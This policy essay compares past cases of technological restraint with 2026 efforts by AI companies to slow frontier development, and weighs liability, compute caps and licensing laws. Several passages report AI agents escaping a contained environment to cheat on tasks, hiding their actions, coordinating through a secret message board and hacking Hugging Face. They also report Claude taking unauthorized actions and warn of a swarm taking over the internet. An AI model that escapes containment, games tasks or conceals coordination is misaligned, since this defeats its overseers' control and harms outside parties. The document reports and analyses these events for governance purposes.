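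The dangers of recombinant DNA turned out to be minimal, and officials relaxed many of the rules. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) recount in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that human insulin, new vaccines and pest-resistant crops followed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept bans on dangerous research. Asilomar is good evidence that they may accept a short pause in work they want to resume. Berg (2004) doubted in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the approach would work on newer controversies, partly because they are "often beset with economic self-interest".

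Heritable gene editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that future generations inherit. Parents who carry genetic diseases might want it, as might those who hope for taller or cleverer children. *Trust in Science* observes that when the editing tool CRISPR made such editing practical, scientists called for a ban on some uses and then held a conference, much as they had in the 1970s. Dozens of countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

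In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint on heritable editing has otherwise held since about 2015, with no confirmed births from anyone else's experiments. Grace finds this striking because countries have held back largely without a formal agreement, even though genetic enhancement could make them more competitive. But there is still demand, and in 2025 Preventive, an American startup, raised about $30 million to study heritable editing.

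Armies wanted biological weapons for most of the twentieth century. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The weapons were unpredictable, the United States already had nuclear ones, and American research might have helped poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for checking whether members comply.

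The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme in secret, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

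Even so, Imperiale and Casadevall report that 188 countries have joined the convention and that no state has carried out a documented biological attack on another in its 50 years. The norm against using these weapons has held much better than the ban on developing them. This is a discouraging precedent for AGI, because a system could escape control during development, before anyone decided to use it. Nixon also gave up a weapon that his generals could easily do without. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that armed forces want the most hazardous abilities of AI, which makes mutual restraint implausible.

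Mirror life is the most recent case. The molecules in living things come in left-handed or right-handed forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Synthetic biologists wanted to make one because they were curious and because it could produce medicines that the body breaks down slowly. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create one. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

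This restraint has held for two years, but researchers have given up little by it. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell. The case shows that researchers may give up a goal before it has hurt anyone, at least while few careers and no large companies depend on it.

### How AGI compares

| Technology | Reward and its timing | Capable actors | Visible harm | Substitutes | Detection |
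| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering | About $10 billion a year for a large country, by mid-century | Large countries | None so far | Cutting emissions, sea walls | Easy at full scale |
| Nuclear power | Billions a year per country, over decades | Dozens of countries | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Coal, gas, renewables | Easy |
| Challenge trials | Billions for a vaccine maker, within months | A few companies | Past abuse of patients | Ordinary trials | Easy |
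| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | Many laboratories | None | Few | Hard |
| Heritable editing | Uncertain, over a generation | Many laboratories and clinics | He Jiankui's experiment | Embryo screening | Hard before birth |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain military advantage | Dozens of countries | Sverdlovsk, long concealed | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hard |
| Mirror life | Modest, a decade or more away | None yet | None | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Hard |
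| AGI | Billions already, perhaps trillions later | Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly in two countries | No catastrophe yet | Existing AI, for many purposes | Data centres easy, their purpose hard |

AGI differs from these technologies most in its reward. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in nearly $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $16 billion that Heninger thinks America loses in a year by paying too much for electricity. Work towards AGI also makes money along the way. Maas lists features that helped people abandon past technologies, including public aversion and a long wait for an uncertain payoff with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. In 2022, he thought AI mostly lacked these features. The public seems to have become more averse to AI since then, judging by the 64% of Americans who want developers to hold back superhuman AI.

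Restraint is easier because few actors are capable of building AGI. Watching a dozen companies is far easier than watching every biology laboratory. Frontier AI also needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments can track these largely because so few factories can make them. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Detection will also get harder if better methods let developers build AGI with fewer chips.

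Existing AI can substitute for AGI only if every developer accepts the same limit, as under the regime that *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes. Otherwise customers would move to whichever company had the better model. By contrast, Italy could give up nuclear power while France kept it, because French reactors didn't make Italian gas plants any less useful.

### Objections to drawing lessons from these cases

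AI Impacts went looking for examples of restraint, so its list can't show how often restraint succeeds. Nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people did build. Maas also sees a bias in the other direction, because weapons that nobody built are mostly forgotten, and later generations tend to assume they would never have worked. One of his examples is Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Without knowing how many cases of each kind are missing, no one can turn this history into a probability that people will give up or hold back AGI.

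Another objection is that people come back to technologies they gave up. The startup Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. But its launches were tiny, and Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) still described the field as limited to modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments.

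Nuclear power is making a more serious return, partly because of AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes technology companies as nuclear power's newest advocates, because data centres need electricity around the clock. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* reports that the Trump administration has made expansion a priority and that investors are funding new reactor designs.

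These revivals are evidence that a permanent ban on AGI would not be easy, but they are much weaker evidence against a temporary ban. Between 1978 and 2013, American companies started building almost no reactors that they later finished. A similar 35-year delay in AGI would give safety researchers far more time than most of them expect to have.

Few of these technologies offered profits on AI's scale, which is the hardest objection to answer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a worldwide halt but concedes that past cases often involved modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful well before developers would have to stop.

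The rewards often looked large when people began holding a technology back. Biologists in 1974 expected recombinant DNA to produce important drugs soon, though this took longer than they thought. *Wired*'s writers were confident there was a market for human clones. Holding a technology back can also make it look less valuable than it would have become. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until opposition and regulation slowed construction from about 1970. Companies then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high costs became another argument against them.

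This reply shows that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, but not that they would give up AGI, because giving up an expected reward is different from giving up one they already depend on. Berg's colleagues had no shareholders and no computing contracts to honour. Among the seven cases, only nuclear power was already a big business when governments turned against it, and coal could replace it.

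### What the precedents imply for AGI

Some governments will probably restrict AGI even if doing so hurts them considerably, and others will probably choose not to follow. An accident could change policy within months, as Fukushima did in Germany, where the government decided to phase out nuclear power and accepted more deaths from air pollution than the phase-out was likely to prevent. The public's reaction to an AI disaster might be just as misdirected, with voters demanding limits on the product involved while research on more dangerous systems continued.

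Limits that varied from country to country were good enough for people worried about nuclear waste, since half as many reactors produce about half as much waste. Korzekwa warns that the same degree of success would not be enough if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. None of the seven cases settles whether every capable actor would give up a technology that already makes money and has no equally good substitute.

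The seven cases also offer little guidance on whether AI companies would stop by themselves. Scientists volunteered to stop with recombinant DNA and mirror life, before either had become an industry. Where a lot of money was already at stake, the pressure to stop came mostly from outsiders such as regulators, voters and ethics boards. None of the cases involved a company choosing, without outside pressure, to give up a product that was earning it billions.

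## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down

In 2026 the leaders of four American AI developers publicly agreed, without any law requiring it, that their industry should slow down. They called this pacing, meaning that frontier models would keep improving, but more slowly. None of them proposed giving up AGI. But fear had changed what they were willing to say, and their conduct over the next three months is some evidence of how much else it changed.

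### From the July statement to September 12

In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI. OpenAI said instead that week that democratic governments should decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down. The request was modest enough that someone who wanted to continue at full speed for now could still sign. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's Shane Legg,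 and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories also wrote that nobody had slowed down yet because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone.

The same summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Martin describes how the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on tasks OpenAI had given them, and hid what they were doing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. In late August the company published a 37-page account. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had coordinated through a secret message board. OpenAI had asked for this analysis but limited it to the events of July 7 to 13.

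Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had incidents, during tests in which it had deliberately switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave safety work to researchers who normally train new models, and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. OpenAI was also delaying some work, but Axios wrote that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

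In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), echoed the warning.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Saturday, September 12 (Amodei 2026). He began with his reasons for building AI. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He then gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm, if no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm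 might be able to take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

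Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports when the replies came. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" after an hour. He had signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, but had not joined the industry's own more recent calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details "need working through".

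Amodei had not supported the 2023 call for a pause. He thought developers would have learned little from the extra time, because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He writes that safety researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

### Investors and the White House

Altman said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. OpenAI delayed its public offering but kept raising money. By the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

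AI shares fell the following week. Some members of Congress wanted to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to outlaw the most advanced systems. But David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have the rules written in their favour.

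Trump opposed a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his pushback among the main obstacles, along with competition and the profit motive. On September 29 he brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia to the White House to sign an accord that he called "morally binding". They agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

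Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Sacks treated the accord as settling the matter, while Amodei called it "a start". The White House was better placed than anyone to assure each company that the others would slow down too, but a promise to press ahead carefully doesn't give them that assurance.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already been working inside Anthropic for a month when Amodei promised to let evaluators in. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, was there from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

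On November 5 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
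| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Performance on tasks with clear answers is also weak evidence of performance on messier work.

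METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

News outlets contrasted this finding with Amodei's essay. One Associated Press headline read *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026). But most of the year that METR measured came before the essay, so the finding can't show that Anthropic broke its word. If anything, it supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up, and it shows how large a speedup a slowdown would have to offset.

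In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

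Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That precaution would make sense whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or wanted to protect its own lead.

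Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can work without legal backing. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company would earn far less than its employees and might end up applying for jobs there. METR did publish a conclusion that was less flattering than Anthropic's August report, which is some evidence of independence. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR about evidence the rival could not see.

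### What the companies did

Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and its shares began trading on November 19. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

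Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and other safety work, as Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build that model's successors. A fixed wait adds proportionally more time as the cycle between models gets shorter. Fourteen days would lengthen a two-month cycle by nearly a quarter and double a two-week cycle.

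Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but it is much less so compared with the speed-up that METR found. If Anthropic lost six full weeks in a year, the remaining 46 weeks at twice the old pace would still bring as much progress as 21 months once did. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old pace, they would bring as much as about 14 months did. The company will probably lose less than six weeks, because it can keep improving models that it has already pretrained.

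OpenAI reportedly paused for 11 days in September. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by closer to six weeks over the autumn. OpenAI would have needed that delay, rather than choosing it to let safety research catch up. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators as Anthropic had. But on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. By mid-November it had followed GPT-6 Astra with another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

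Google and SpaceXAI signed the accord, but Hassabis and Musk had not committed their companies to anything specific in their posts. Berkowitz wrote the day after Amodei's essay that nothing similar was happening in China. If Chinese developers do slow down, the cause is more likely to be American chip rules than fear of AI. Moonshot expects longer gaps between its models because it may lose access to Nvidia's chips.

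### Why they did it

The companies probably had several motives, but alarm was a bigger one than the sceptics think. Anthropic paused some training and reassigned engineers before Amodei's essay won it any praise. In June OpenAI had wanted governments to decide, but in September Altman said the company didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

Amodei fears AI but keeps building it because, he says, the size of the danger depends on how carefully people build it, and careful developers can make it very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also thinks a careful company improves the others, because rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

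A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made a similar argument with illustrative numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology first and only 60% when someone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. This leaves out Anthropic's chance of finishing first (p) and the risk it adds by making everyone hurry (d), which are both in the formula for a careful company joining a race, p(r − c) > d. The difference in risk (r − c) is 20 percentage points. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of finishing first, its presence lowers the risk by six points, so it helps only if the added risk is less than six points. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but nobody has measured the added risk.

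Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a poor trade in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that the standard of responsibility they are racing towards is still far too low.

Staff pressure is hard to separate from the executives' own alarm, because several executives signed the employees' statement. But Amodei says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become much more interested in it. If a company's researchers care about harm to the rest of the world and might leave over it, the company has its own reason to limit that harm. Such pressure doesn't always work, though. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed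 safety concerns from inside the company some months before its models hacked anyone.

The companies also had political reasons to promise restraint. Amodei published his first essay in September, less than two months before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This explanation fits the essay's timing better than it fits Amodei's later position. In his second essay, published after the elections, he asks for mandatory testing, wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. However, a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to help write it.

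Karpf suspects that Amodei wants rules that suit Anthropic. The company was ahead in September and already did much of the testing that it wanted the government to require of everyone. A leader also gains if all companies slow down together, because its lead lasts longer. This motive explains the September proposals well, but not why Altman and Musk endorsed them within hours, or why Anthropic later delayed its own model before any law required its rivals to do the same.

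*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a commercial explanation: spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. OpenAI has the most to gain from a cheaper race because its losses are widening. Anthropic would save little by delaying a training run, because it can't cancel about 70% of its computing contracts, though it could use the spare capacity to serve customers.

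Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced it, adding about $260 billion to the company's value. One day's rise is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. But it counts against Martin's argument that the market would punish a company for slowing down, and it makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice than Amodei implies. Investors may not have minded because Anthropic kept selling all its existing products. The fall in September followed a call for the whole industry to slow down, which could threaten the growth investors had paid for.

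Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have been about to spend those weeks refining its existing models anyway. Only people inside the company know when pretraining would otherwise have started. An embedded evaluator could find out, and rivals would need someone to check claims like this before they slowed down in return.

### How much time one company can buy

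A company that slows down alone can delay the most capable AI only by as much as its lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead of every other developer and waits six weeks, the next big advance comes six weeks later. If it waits a year, the advance comes only three months later, because a rival gets there first. If Anthropic is in second place, waiting doesn't delay the advance at all, though its own systems may become safer.

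Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads set the limits:

| Who slows down | Who overtakes them | Longest delay before that happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leading American company | Another American company | A few months |
| Every American company | A Chinese developer | 6 to 12 months |
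| American and Chinese developers | Nobody close behind | As long as the agreement lasts |

He accepts the second limit. He wrote in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. But he said that safety researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. By his figures, American companies acting together could give them only one year, and doing so would use up the companies' whole lead.

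Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls. These could allow a longer slowdown by holding China back, though they might also make China more determined to build its own AGI. Someone who thinks China's government mainly wants AI to be widely used would expect that America could slow down for longer, because a country that isn't racing is less likely to overtake. How long America could slow down depends both on how far behind Chinese models are, which Amodei's figures describe, and on how hard China would push if America slowed down.

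In the United States, antitrust law is part of the obstacle, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly look a lot like a cartel. Altman is right that a company doesn't need an antitrust exemption to make its own models safer, but Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Amodei's second essay therefore proposes legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that would also apply to his rivals.

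## Laws that would make AGI development less rewarding

When Anthropic delays a model by itself, its rivals can take its customers. A law that slowed every American developer at once would remove that problem, and it could also make AGI a worse investment. Liability makes a company expect to pay for more of the harm it causes. Taxes raise its costs, and caps on computing power limit what it can sell. Licences and waiting periods delay the reward, while a ban adds the risk of prison.

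### Liability and insurance

A negligence rule makes a company pay for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Amodei wants a negligence rule for AI companies. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that they should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them.

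A negligence rule can make developers more careful, but it gives careful developers no reason to stop. If a company uses the best known methods and a disaster still happens, it owes nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the damage anyway, so the risk that remains affects its decision whether to build AGI at all.

Under strict liability, a company that could pay for any damage it caused would count the expected damage as a cost of a project. If the project has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion in damage, that cost is $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its expected bill is at most $10 billion, and victims bear the other $90 billion. Also, no one could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

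In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes recovering the missing money from smaller accidents. Courts would add punitive damages when an accident showed that a developer had risked a disaster too large to pay for. Suppose the project above also has a 10% chance of a minor accident with the same cause. A $900 billion penalty for that accident has an expected cost of $90 billion, which equals the missing amount. But the penalty would nearly bankrupt the company over an accident that hurt few people. It might also not survive an appeal, because the US Supreme Court rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm. And the disaster could happen before the minor accident, when no penalty has yet been imposed.

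Weil also favours compulsory insurance, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) provides some evidence that this works. In Michigan, a state fund had paid for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks. After owners had to buy private insurance instead, leaks fell by more than 20%. But AGI would be harder to insure, because insurers could base their fuel tank prices on thousands of leaks and there have been no AGI disasters. Insurers also have too little money. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, held less than $1 trillion of capital worldwide in 2025. Even if they put up half of that for one developer, its expected cost would rise from $10 billion to about $15 billion.

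Liability can stop companies from building a technology, but a government that wants the technology can limit that liability. In the 1950s, American companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could ruin them and insurers would not cover the full damage. Congress wanted reactors, so in 1957 it capped the companies' liability. A government that believes it is in a race for AGI could do the same for AI developers.

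Companies can also limit their liability by moving dangerous work into small firms with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* that attempts to escape liability raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A court can sometimes make the parent company pay, but that takes years.

Strict liability could also stop worthwhile projects, because the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose AI brings society $500 billion in benefits, of which its developer keeps $50 billion, and the expected damage is $100 billion. Society gains $400 billion overall, but the developer loses $50 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues, who proposed controlled trials of AI systems, find that liability works best when combined with compulsory testing. If tests are cheap, the combination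 comes close to the ideal even when developers can't pay for all the damage they cause. Courts and state legislatures can impose liability without Congress, while most of the other proposals need a federal law.

### Caps and taxes on computing power

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would limit computing power directly. His *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) calls for an indefinite limit on the computation used to train any one neural network and another on how fast the network runs, with security features in the chips to enforce both. Training GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 operations, and he thought that number might mark the line between systems that compete with people and systems that surpass them. His later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, suggests limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system.

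A cap would reduce the reward for being first, because every developer could eventually reach the cap and would then have to compete on price. Investors would have little reason to pay for a data centre built only to train a bigger model.

Better training methods would weaken a cap on computation. If developers learned each year to do the same work with half the computation, a model trained with 10^27 operations in ten years would match one that needs 10^30 today. Regulators would have to halve the cap every year to hold capabilities steady. Aguirre also notes that training takes considerably less computation when developers start from an existing AI, so a cap has to include the computation used to train the earlier model.

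A tax on compute is gentler, because a company that values AGI highly enough can pay it. In the invented example from the first section, the company stopped once its costs rose from 30 to more than 50, so a tax would have to raise them by about two-thirds to stop it. A smaller tax would slow development but might not make it safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which raises the chance of winning. Among equal rivals, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if performance depends on spending more strongly than safety does. Otherwise the tax mostly cuts safety work, and nobody has measured which case applies to AGI.

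They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer compete. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes things worse, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AGI safer by backing the most responsible company.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two other ways to take money or computing power from the industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that in June he introduced a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which would finance a public investment fund. A one-time tax would do little to discourage AGI development, since a company would owe the same amount whether it continued or stopped. It would deter investors only if they expected Congress to impose it again.

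In March Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt new data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that the halt would last until Congress passed rules on matters such as government approval of AI products, job losses and the use of union labour in construction. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that the bill would limit internet capacity and slow critical services. The halt would also make existing data centres more valuable, favouring companies that already have long contracts for them.

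### Licences, waits and blocked releases

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
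| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed outsiders test models, and can block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do |
| Speed limit | Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors |
| Pacing | Companies may not train or deploy models whose safety has fallen behind their abilities |

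The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer he would be willing to wait if his rivals had to wait too.

The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law would limit a company to four to six generations a year, however quickly AI learned to build AI. A 14-day wait would allow 26. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait absurd. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

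A speed limit would also make a small lead less valuable, because the leader could not immediately use its new model to pull further ahead. Companies might evade the limit by releasing a series of models that each fell just short of "significantly more capable". Anthropic's version lets a new model do safety and security work during the wait, which is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable.

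Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and it was much weaker than these principles. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

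Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. The draft also required the court to consider how blocking a model would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing it might hurt people. So the more customers came to depend on a model, the harder it would be to block. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates AI research.

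Both Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles rely on evaluators, and the draft would have let developers pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Evidence from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports his prediction. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and checked some of their readings, false reports of compliance fell by 80% and the factories polluted less. The same changes would be easy to write into an AI law, though it is harder to check whether a model is dangerous than to check a pollution reading.

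An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for licensed evaluators and the power to block training. He may have changed his mind or yielded to the critics, but Anthropic has more to lose from a strict law now that its chief executive has described one in detail and asked for it.

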